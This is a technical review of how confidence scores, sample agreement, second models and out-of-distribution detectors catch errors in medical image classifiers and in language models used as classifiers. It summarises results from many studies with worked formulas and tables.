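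A confidence score that does well at one outside hospital may do badly at another, so an operator can't rely on a test at just one. Of the methods tested, DeVries and Taylor's did best on skin photographs from a New York hospital but did poorly on photographs from a Barcelona hospital. Among the confident errors they examined, Bungert and colleagues found malignant lesions from New York that were small, bright and round, like the benign lesions in the training data. The images therefore contained features the network associated with the wrong label, as with the chest drains described earlier.

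### Two chest X-ray models at three sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested thresholds set in advance, as an operator would use them. They trained two networks, a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer, on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital in the United States. They then tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from NIH, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network checked every test X-ray for up to 12 findings, making 303,768 present-or-absent decisions.

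Each finding had its own threshold, chosen on NIH data to balance missed findings against false alarms. If $p$ is the network's probability for a finding and $t$ the threshold, the decision margin is

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The network reports the finding when the margin $m$ is positive, and the absolute value of $m$ is the confidence score. For example, a threshold of 0.3 and a probability of 0.6 give a margin of 1.25.

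Both networks still ranked patients well at the new hospitals. DenseNet-121's average AUROC for detecting disease fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford on the eight findings common to both. It rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 at Hanoi on the ten findings that could be compared, perhaps because radiologists had labelled the Hanoi images more carefully.

The thresholds transferred much less well. DenseNet-121 had detected 42.4% of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases at NIH, but at Stanford it detected 0.8%, or one of 121. The transformer detected none. For an enlarged heart, DenseNet-121's sensitivity fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. Yet its AUROC at Stanford was above 0.82 for both findings. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high if all the scores for a finding fall together, even when those of sick patients drop below the threshold.

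Such a fall can also turn a correct result into a silent failure. Suppose an X-ray showing edema would have had a margin of 1 at the old hospital, but the new scanner lowers it by 3, to −2. The network then reports no edema, with twice the confidence it would have had in the correct answer.

Sensitivity rose for some findings. At Stanford, for example, the transformer detected collapsed lung tissue in 70.0% of cases, up from 49.5%. The table summarises DenseNet-121's results over all findings. The last row shows how well the margin separated correct positive results from false alarms.

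| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings present that the network missed | 55% | 70% | 66% |
| Positive results that were false alarms | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| AUROC of the margin for positive results | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The hospitals had different mixtures of findings, so the first two rows don't measure the effect of the move alone. Across the two networks and three sites, the margin's AUROC for positive results was between 0.646 and 0.685 in five of the six combinations, and 0.607 in the sixth. This is better than chance but of limited use for routing. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of DenseNet-121's positive results with the largest margins cut the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, or about 244 of the 580 results kept. The margin was better at separating missed findings from correct negative results, with an AUROC between 0.697 and 0.842 for DenseNet-121.

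The researchers mainly asked whether saliency maps could find errors that the margin missed. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction, and hospitals may show it to doctors as a check on the model. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point on the map fell inside the area radiologists had marked for 57.5% of DenseNet-121's findings and 38.1% of the transformer's. Other radiologists asked to mark a representative point placed it correctly in 88.8% of cases.

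The study measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. A map that placed 80% of its emphasis on a chest region covering half the image would score 1.6, and a map with evenly spread emphasis would score 1. At NIH and Stanford, this score separated correct from incorrect positive results about as well as chance, with an AUROC between 0.484 and 0.536. In Hanoi, the AUROC was 0.618 for DenseNet-121 and 0.522 for the transformer.

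Chapagai and colleagues then used NIH data to train a simple error detector that combined the margin with whether the prediction stayed the same on a mirrored X-ray. Adding the saliency measure raised the detector's AUROC for positive results by at most 0.005, and the confidence intervals ruled out a gain above 0.011. In Hanoi, it lowered AUROC by 0.023 for the DenseNet-121 detector. The detector had learned to treat maps concentrated on the chest as a sign of error because they were slightly more common among wrong results at NIH, but in Hanoi they were more common among correct ones. Retraining the detector with local labels removed this conflict but didn't improve the detection of false alarms. It did improve the detection of missed findings at Stanford and, for DenseNet-121, in Hanoi, raising AUROC by 0.024 to 0.052.

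A confident false alarm usually comes from strong evidence for a disease, and that evidence tends to lie in the chest, where a doctor would expect it. For DenseNet-121, the map is also a rearrangement of the score, because its values add up to the logit for the finding, apart from a constant. Two other explanation methods gave similar results, so the failure isn't specific to one kind of map. However, the study measured only how strongly the maps focused on the chest, not how radiologists would use them.

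Some of the errors counted at NIH may in fact have been correct predictions, because software extracted the labels from written reports and sometimes missed a finding. The Stanford and Hanoi results are more trustworthy because radiologists provided the labels. The recommendation is to set new thresholds with local labelled cases before using a model, and to look for errors using its margin rather than its saliency maps.

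### Does instability expose confident errors?

Another possible warning sign is that a model's view of an image changes a lot when the image changes a little. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, rotated each chest X-ray by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions. They added up how far the rotations moved the image's features $f$, computed by an encoder called RAD-DINO:

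$$s(x) = \sum_{t} \lVert f(t(x)) - f(x) \rVert$$

Here $t(x)$ is a rotated version of image $x$. The researchers then divided 42,918 test images from one hospital collection into four groups, from most to least stable.

Models missed more disease in the least stable group. For pleural effusion, a classifier based on RAD-DINO had a sensitivity of 79% in the third group and 61% in the least stable one. Its average confidence for patients without an effusion rose from 0.82 to 0.92. The researchers concluded that instability exposes a model's confident errors.

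The study's own figures cast doubt on this. A group's average confidence lies between the averages for its sick and healthy patients, and how close it is to each gives an estimate of the proportion who were sick. That estimate and the reported sensitivity and precision (the share of positive results that were right) together give approximate error rates for the same classifier.

| | Third group | Least stable group |
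|---|---|---|
| Films with an effusion, estimated | 21% | 7% |
| Sensitivity | 79% | 61% |
| Precision | 57% | 56% |
| Missed effusions per 100 films, estimated | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| All errors per 100 films, estimated | 17 | 6 |
| Average confidence | 82% | 91% |

The least stable films had about a third as many errors as the next group. The classifier was about 94% accurate on them, above its average confidence of 91%, so it wasn't overconfident on this group as a whole. Accuracy was also above average confidence in the other three conditions. A hospital that chose films for review by instability could therefore send reviewers a group with relatively few errors.

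The lower sensitivity still matters to the sick patients in that group. But AUROC for detecting disease was higher there (0.925 against 0.883), which suggests that the classifier could recognise an effusion but the threshold of 0.5 was too high for these films. Shu and colleagues suggest a different threshold as one possible remedy. The gap in sensitivity remained when they repeated the comparison with each disease equally common across the groups. This is unsurprising because sensitivity is calculated only from sick patients, so it doesn't depend on how many there are.

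The study didn't measure whether instability separated individual errors from correct predictions, or test it at another hospital. Chapagai and colleagues did both with a simpler measure, the difference between a network's predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image. For positive results, this difference separated errors from correct predictions less well than the margin did in five of the six combinations of network and site. In the sixth, DenseNet-121 at Stanford, the two performed about equally well (0.616 for the difference and 0.607 for the margin).

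### Where referral continued to help

Confidence can remain useful on new data. Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, trained five networks to recognise abnormalities in endoscopic images of the digestive tract. All 837 training images had the same pixel dimensions, and the 5,909 test images had different dimensions. AUROC for detecting an abnormality was 0.723, compared with 0.994 when the researchers split the images at random.

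Referral improved accuracy from 68.3% on all the images to 85.2% on the most confident quarter. That quarter contained about 12% of all the errors, roughly half of what a random quarter would contain. Confidence from a single network worked almost as well as confidence from the ensemble, consistent with Bernhardt and colleagues' finding that elaborate scores rarely have a large advantage.

The result is much less encouraging for a clinic, though. The system sent three quarters of the images to doctors and still missed 39% of the abnormalities in the images it kept. The reported figures imply about 220 silent failures, of which about 200 were missed abnormalities. The researchers used the test images to set the cutoff for the most confident quarter, and a threshold set beforehand could have accepted a very different share. The study also cannot isolate the effect of resolution, because image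 size may be related to the device or the part of the body, and the training set was much smaller than usual.

Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) provide stronger evidence in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, because they set their uncertainty threshold using only the training data, before looking at outside data. They trained networks on 941 tissue slides to distinguish two types of lung cancer and measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. On one outside collection, an ordinary network classified 85.3% of patients correctly, while 97.5% of the dropout version's confident predictions were correct. On 190 slides from the Mayo Clinic, the corresponding figures were 94.1% and 100%.

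The threshold also worked for cancers in other organs if they were one of the two types. About 59% of 2,456 adenocarcinomas from outside the lung received a confident prediction, and 95.2% of those predictions were right. The new slides still contained the features that distinguished the two types in the training data, which may explain why confidence remained useful. When one type was ten times as common as the other in the training data, the method's confident predictions were no better than those of an ordinary network.

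The researchers also tested the system on 4,015 slides of tumours that belonged to neither type, so no answer could be correct. The system made no confident prediction for 78.5% of them, but it confidently diagnosed the other 862 as one of the two cancers.

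## Confidence in language models used as classifiers

Operators can use a large language model as a classifier, for example to sort documents, extract the result of a medical trial or label posts for content moderation. Unlike an image classifier, the model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the operator has to decide what to use as a confidence score.

### Where the score comes from

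Before a language model writes a token, it uses a softmax to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt asks for an option letter, the operator can read off the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C", much as with an image classifier. Longer answers need a rule for combining token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 have a joint probability of 0.68 but a geometric mean of 0.88. Only the joint probability penalises long answers, so the two measures can rank the same answers differently. Both measure how likely the model was to write those words, so a popular misconception can score highly even though it is false.

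The operator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage alongside its answer, even when the vendor hides the token probabilities. But the model generates this percentage as text, just as it generates the answer, and it isn't guaranteed to match how often the model is right.

A third option is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how often the answers agree. If eight of ten samples give the same label, the confidence is 80%. For free text, software groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates the semantic entropy,

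$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in group $c$. Ten samples split 6, 3 and 1 have an entropy of 0.90, and ten matching samples have an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value. Like the members of a deep ensemble, repeated samples reveal only the errors on which they disagree.

### Questions from a new domain

Well before the current generation of models, Kamath, Jia and Liang found in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) that token probabilities could mislead. They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, to train a model that answers a question by picking a phrase from a passage. They then tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and one of five other collections. The model got 81% of SQuAD questions right, but only 18% to 48% of those in the other collections. Its confidence fell on the new questions, but not enough to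 match its lower accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, about 80% of its SQuAD answers were right, compared with 45% of the others.

The researchers addressed this with a calibrator, a separate and much simpler model that predicts whether an answer is right from the five highest softmax probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from another collection, which was never the one used in the test because an operator can't know which unfamiliar questions will arrive. With the calibrator, the system could answer 56.1% of the questions at 80% accuracy, up from 48.2% with softmax confidence alone. Ranking every right answer above every wrong one would have allowed 74.9%.

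The calibrator had almost no advantage when all the test questions came from one source. The main problem was that the same score meant different things for different sources, which made the ranking less reliable when the researchers mixed them. Passage length helped, probably because it indicated where a question came from. When Kamath and colleagues had labelled questions from the actual new source, retraining the question-answering model worked better than training a calibrator.

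### When every sample repeats the error

Agreement among samples is misleading when the error is systematic, because a model that has learned a misconception is likely to repeat it in each new sample. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Participants in a university course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, and Ding ran a smaller test on Anthropic's Claude models with ten samples per question. The table shows what would happen if a system automated every answer on which at least 80% of samples agreed. The last column is calculated from the other three.

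| Model | Coverage | Error rate, all answers | Selective risk | Share of errors that escape review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 60% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 48% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 42% | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 42% | 36% | 75% |

For GPT-4.1, referral based on agreement between samples was barely better than random referral. It let 71% of the errors through, while referring a random 23% of answers would have let 77% through. The full GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than the mini version, but its samples agreed more often. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and the questions were hard for it, so its error rates don't describe newer models. The Claude figures come from only 48 questions.

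Some of the agreement was on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding reordered the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its most common answer had the same content in every ordering for only 35% of questions. If an operator reordered the options between samples, this kind of agreement would show up as disagreement.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples per question and separated errors that appeared in every sample from errors that varied between samples. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. They then tested how well different scores distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions.

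| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that every sample repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal values | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes of this model and a second one | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on repeated errors, because their entropy is close to zero by definition and no correct answer can score much lower. Token probability wasn't much better than chance either, and that result is more informative because the measure doesn't use repeated samples.

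A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the numbers inside the network whether an answer is right. It did better but requires labelled answers. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other, its AUROC for repeated errors was only 0.69 to 0.79.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found that many of a small Qwen model's answers to trivia questions, both right and wrong, had an entropy of about zero. No entropy threshold could separate those right answers from the wrong ones. Combining entropy with a probe usually improved referral.

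The researchers also used labelled questions to set thresholds meant to meet a target error rate. With thresholds based on entropy alone, a Mistral model's error rate on biomedical questions stayed well above strict targets. Part of this gap may come from the calculation, which used the model's ordinary error rate whenever a threshold accepted no answers.

### What a reasoning mode changes

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched this mode on and off in two Qwen3 models while keeping their weights the same. For each problem, he calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers match:

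$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ is the number that give the wrong answer $a$. If four of five wrong samples give "12" and the other gives "15", $C$ is 0.6. Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons. For example, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on one set of maths problems.

Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over the ten comparisons. With reasoning on, however, disagreement among samples is less likely to reveal the errors that remain.

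Althoubi weighted each sample by a confidence score in 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, and none was reliably better than a plain majority vote. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high token probability was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on. An operator who turned reasoning on and kept the old confidence rule could end up accepting the worst answers automatically and sending the best ones to human reviewers.

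### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about a fact it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then put an irrelevant introduction before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and some of the answers became wrong. For each of three confidence measures, they chose the threshold that best separated these errors from correct answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still scored above it.

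These errors recurred on the same questions too often to be random noise. The researchers tested questions with two different introductions. Of the trivia questions that produced a confident error from a Llama model with at least one introduction, 27% did so with both, compared with about 4% expected by chance.

Training one Mistral model to follow instructions made its confidence scores less useful. About 20% of the original model's errors had a token probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a token probability above 0.9. A threshold suited to the original would therefore have let more errors through without human review.

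The introduction acts as a small distribution shift, since the question and its correct answer stay the same. The percentages are shares of the wrong answers, not of all answers, and Simhi and colleagues used introductions that they knew would cause errors, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, although the largest did no better than a smaller model from the same family.

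### Asking the model about its own answer

The confidence percentages that models state have been tested less on these hard questions, and the results are poor. Ding asked GPT-4.1 mini for its confidence on 50 competition maths problems, most of which the model got wrong. It gave a usable figure for only three problems, and those averaged 92%. On 50 science questions it gave 39 usable figures, which predicted correctness about as weakly as agreement did.

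The operator can instead show the model its answer and ask whether the answer is right. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a Gemma model confirmed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. At those rates, if 20% of a model's answers were wrong, a system that accepted only confirmed answers without review would accept 92% of all answers, and 15% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

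The benefit of self-checking depends on the task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports error rates for the 80% of answers in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was most confident. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the error rate was 36.9% with average token probability and 27.1% with self-checking. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it was 37.5% with the joint probability of the whole answer and 39.5% with self-checking. For two other small models, self-checking on TruthfulQA was worse than even average token probability.

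### A small model whose referral worked

Referral can work well on a narrow task when the new cases resemble the training cases. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (October 2026), Li adapted a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to read reports of randomised trials. Given a report, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, the model decides whether the outcome significantly increased, significantly decreased or did neither. An added classification layer gives each label a probability, so the confidence score works as it does in an image classifier. Li adjusted the score by temperature scaling on separate validation questions.

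| | All answers | Most confident 80% | Remaining 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,218 | 975 | 243 |
| Errors | 89 | 25 | 64 |
| Error rate | 7.3% | 2.6% | 26% |

The most confident 35% of answers, 427 in all, contained no errors. A human reviewer who checked only the least confident 20% would have found errors in about a quarter of them, and 28% of all errors would have escaped review. If the questions were independent, the true error rate among the other 80%, which would be automated, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7% to 3.8%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because several questions often concern the same report.

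These figures apply to reports from the same collection as the training data, and Li says that calibration under a distribution shift is unmeasured. The model also doesn't always change its answer when the question requires it. Li swapped the treatment and the comparison, which should have changed "increased" to "decreased" and vice versa. The model reversed only 67% of these answers, and its accuracy over all questions fell from 93% to 78%.

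### Asking a second model

Another model might catch errors that a model's own signals miss. Li tested this by sending a small model's least confident answers to Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without special training for the task. Sending 10% of them changed accuracy from 92.7% to 93.4%, too little to establish a gain, and sending half lowered it to 87.7%. Gemma was wrong on 52 of the 89 questions that the small model got wrong, compared with about 11 if the two models' errors were independent.

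Models often give the same wrong answer, too. If two models both miss a four-option question, they would pick the same wrong answer one third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement on wrong answers, reaching 97% for two closely related Llama models. Errors were more strongly correlated when models were more accurate or came from the same developer. An operator who picks the two most accurate models therefore gets a less independent second opinion.

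A vote among many models has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

Tan and colleagues reached a more hopeful result. Llama 3.1-70B repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. This is a stricter test than matching one answer, and the models had more ways to differ because they weren't choosing from a short list of options. The researchers also used the second model differently, giving it the first model's answer and training a probe on its internal values. This produced the improvement in the last row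 of the AUROC table. A larger model from a different family worked best in their comparison.

The least encouraging evidence on second opinions comes from medicine. In October 2026, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (*ClinEdge*, 2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real patient cases, nearly all with X-rays or other images. All seven failed 11 of the cases. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority chose the same wrong option. In one, six systems recommended the same operation for a patient who needed no surgery. No system expressed doubt, asked for better images or declined to answer in any case it failed.

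The researchers chose cases with a feature they expected to mislead the systems, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary patients. They didn't test doctors on the same cases, and they may sell evaluations that use the unpublished cases.

Some shared failures also occur simply because the cases are hard. The systems passed between 16% and 25% of cases, and at those rates all seven would fail about 6 of the 32 cases even if their failures were independent. Pairs of systems had the same result, pass or fail, in 74.4% of cases, compared with 66.8% expected by chance. The fact that systems repeatedly chose the same wrong option is stronger evidence of a shared weakness, but it comes from only 11 cases.

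Asking the same system a question again in a different form might expose some of these errors. Sharma and colleagues presented six of the clinical scenarios as both multiple-choice and open questions. In 16 of 42 comparisons, a system passed one version and failed the other. But all seven systems failed both versions of a scenario in which a child's two limbs needed separate assessment.

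## How out-of-distribution detectors work and whether they find errors

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, also called novelty detectors, score how much an input differs from the training data, whereas confidence scores, repeated samples and second models all check the answer. An operator can set the referral threshold without knowing which predictions are wrong, for example so that 95% of familiar cases pass. This makes OOD detectors attractive when the data may change and nobody has labels for the new cases. But a confident error still goes unreviewed if the detector doesn't flag its input.

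### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest detector reuses softmax confidence and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliar data. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so it discards their overall size. The film with logits 1, 2 and 4 has a confidence of 0.844, and so does a film with logits 6, 7 and 9. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, write the energy score, which keeps this information, as

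$$E(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The two films score 4.17 and 9.17. A higher score counts as more familiar, because the features a network has learned to recognise usually produce large logits. Some papers reverse the sign, so that a lower score counts as more familiar.

### Distance from the training features

Other detectors compare a new image's features with those of the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the formula for a common one, which uses the Mahalanobis distance:

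$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of features, $\mu_c$ is the average for label $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how training images spread around their own label's average. Take a network with only two features:

1. The operator runs the training films through the network and averages the features for each label. Suppose the averages are (0, 1) for no finding, (4, 1) for effusion and (0, 4) for pneumonia.
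2. The operator measures the spread. Suppose films typically differ from their label's average by 2 on the first feature and 0.5 on the second, and the two features vary independently. The distance is then the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the squared spread, which is 4 or 0.25.
3. A new film has features (6, 2). Its distance is 4/4 + 1/0.25 = 5 from effusion, 13 from no finding and 25 from pneumonia.
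4. The smallest distance is 5, so the score is −5.

If the features follow bell curves, about 95% of familiar films lie within a distance of 6 of their label's average, so this film passes. Another film, with features (8, 1), is further from the effusion average in a straight line (4, compared with 2.2 for the first film), but it scores −4 and counts as more familiar because effusion films vary a lot in that direction.

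A nearest-neighbour detector doesn't use averages. Its score is the distance to the $k$-th closest training image, with a minus sign:

$$s(x) = -\lVert f(x) - f(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

Measuring distance to the nearest neighbours helps when one label covers several distinct groups. Suppose films of adults with an effusion cluster around −5 on some feature, and films of children with one cluster around 5. Their average is 0, where there are no films. A new film at 0 gets the best possible Mahalanobis score for that label, but its nearest neighbours are about 5 away.

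### Density models of the input

A density model learns, without labels, how common different inputs are in the training data. It assigns each image a density $p(x)$, and the detector flags images with low density. However, density can be a misleading measure of novelty. Several groups, including Nalisnick and colleagues in 2019, found that such models can assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

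One possible reason is that the region of highest density can contain almost no real cases. If each case consists of 1,000 independent measurements that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest where every measurement is zero. But many small deviations add up, so nearly every real case lies about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ away from that point. A case with all zeros would be very strange, yet a perfect density model would assign it a higher density than every real case.

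Li and colleagues add that the density of familiar data gives no information about where unfamiliar data will fall. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar values flags anything far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.855. A model wrongly centred far to the left has a higher AUROC, 0.921, because it scores larger values as less familiar and the unfamiliar values happen to be larger. The researchers found the same pattern in the features of an ImageNet classifier, where detection improved steadily as they made their model of the familiar features less accurate.

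### Training with example outliers

In the approaches above, the detector sees only familiar data. Outlier exposure adds example outliers to the classifier's training and penalises confident answers on them:

$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\Bigr]$$

The first term is the usual training loss. The second is smallest when the network gives all $K$ labels the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

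When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure, it became better at detecting most new classes but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the outlier photographs. Its accuracy on altered images of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%. Outlier exposure could therefore make a hospital's network misread more films from a new scanner.

The researchers also tried adding an "other" label. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans into "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

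### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that a safety monitor should reject wrong predictions, and that unusual inputs are only a stand-in for them. Usual and unusual inputs can each lead to right or wrong predictions.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Usual input | An ordinary film that the network reads correctly. A novelty detector lets it through, as it should. | A film of an effusion without a drain, which the network calls healthy. A novelty detector lets the error through. |
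| Unusual input | A film from a new scanner that the network still reads correctly. A novelty detector refers it needlessly. | A film of a disease that isn't among the labels. A novelty detector refers it, as it should. |

There is also no clear boundary between usual and unusual images, whereas labels on test images show which predictions are wrong. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step, a detector that flagged every brightened image would have rejected about four correct predictions for each error.

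To test the limits of detection, researchers used the known origin of each image to simulate a perfect detector, with 27 unfamiliar test sets and two types of network. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the network was necessarily wrong about all of them. The perfect detector still found less than 93% of all errors in the median test, because the network also misclassified familiar images. It found a smaller share when the unfamiliar images were damaged or deliberately altered to fool the network, and it also rejected many correct predictions.

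These shares depend heavily on the proportion of images that are unfamiliar. Suppose a network misclassifies 6% of familiar images and every image of a new class. If the two kinds are equally common, a detector that flags every new-class image and no familiar ones catches 94% of the errors. If only one image in 100 belongs to a new class, the same detector catches 14%.

The choice of test also changed which detector looked best. Among six real detectors, Outside-the-Box found the largest share of errors, but this advantage wasn't apparent when the researchers tested how well the detectors recognised unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the training features of each class and rejects anything outside them. When the researchers left out training images that the network had misclassified, since these outliers stretch the boxes, the share of errors it found rose from 75% to 77%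 and precision stayed at 68%.

Researchers working on automated aircraft landing also distinguish out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different check, which rejects a prediction if the meaningful features it should depend on are missing inside the network. The check is meant to catch images that look valid and produce a confident output without those features.

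### What a second signal adds

A detector that finds fewer errors than confidence does can still be useful if it finds some that confidence misses. As a hypothetical example, a set of 1,000 cases might contain 100 errors.

| Rule | Cases referred | Errors found | Errors that escape review | Error rate among automated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 200 | 50 | 50 | 6.3% |
| High novelty | 200 | 40 | 60 | 7.5% |
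| Both signals | 50 | 20 | 80 | 8.4% |
| Either signal | 350 | 70 | 30 | 4.6% |

The two signals overlap on 50 cases, so if either signal is enough to refer a case, reviewers receive 200 + 200 − 50 = 350 cases. They find 50 + 40 − 20 = 70 errors, and 30 remain.

Adding the novelty detector thus refers 150 more cases and finds 20 more errors than using confidence alone. But a fair comparison must allow both methods the same 350 referrals. The operator could instead raise the confidence threshold to refer another 150 cases. If those cases contain 25 errors, the novelty detector wastes reviewers' time. If they contain only 10, as they might when the remaining errors are very confident ones, the detector is worth having. A study that reports only the 20 extra errors doesn't show whether the detector is better than raising the threshold.

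### Methods from four fields on one task

Jaeger and colleagues observed that four groups of researchers claimed to be solving the same problem but tested their methods differently. Studies of misclassification detection and selective classification mostly used familiar data, while studies of OOD detection used new classes. Work on predictive uncertainty often mixed ranking with calibration. Jaeger's team therefore ran a dozen scores from all four fields through one test, which rewards a score for giving wrong predictions low confidence, whatever caused the error.

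They trained classifiers on six image collections and tested them on the original kind of data, damaged images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, photographs or slides from new sources, and new classes. In the new-class tests, they left out errors on familiar images so that flagging them would neither raise nor lower a detector's score. The table gives AURC as a percentage for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

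| Test | Softmax | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no shift | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, damaged images | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar varieties | 7.0 | 8.6 | 15.8 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 7.1 | 8.8 | 17.0 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 6.3 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 with new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 21.9 |
| House numbers with new classes from CIFAR-100 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

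Softmax, either plain or averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs, was best or close to best on every test without new classes. Mahalanobis distance had a worse (higher) AURC than plain softmax on all 12 of those tests, but it beat softmax on most of the new-class tests, usually by a small margin. AURC values on the new-class tests are high partly because the system must eventually accept the new-class images as coverage rises. If half the images belong to new classes, even a perfect ordering has an AURC of 15%.

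"Softmax" covers two versions, one with averaging over dropout runs and one without, and the choice between them can matter. For the transformer on slides from a new hospital, averaging raised AURC (the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better) from 6.3% to 30.4%.

AURC reflects accuracy as well as ranking, so a method that separates errors from correct predictions better can still have a worse AURC. Corbière's *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes ConfidNet, a second network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true label. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet separated errors from correct predictions better than softmax with dropout. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and on CIFAR-100 it had the better AURC, 6.7% against 7.3% for ConfidNet.

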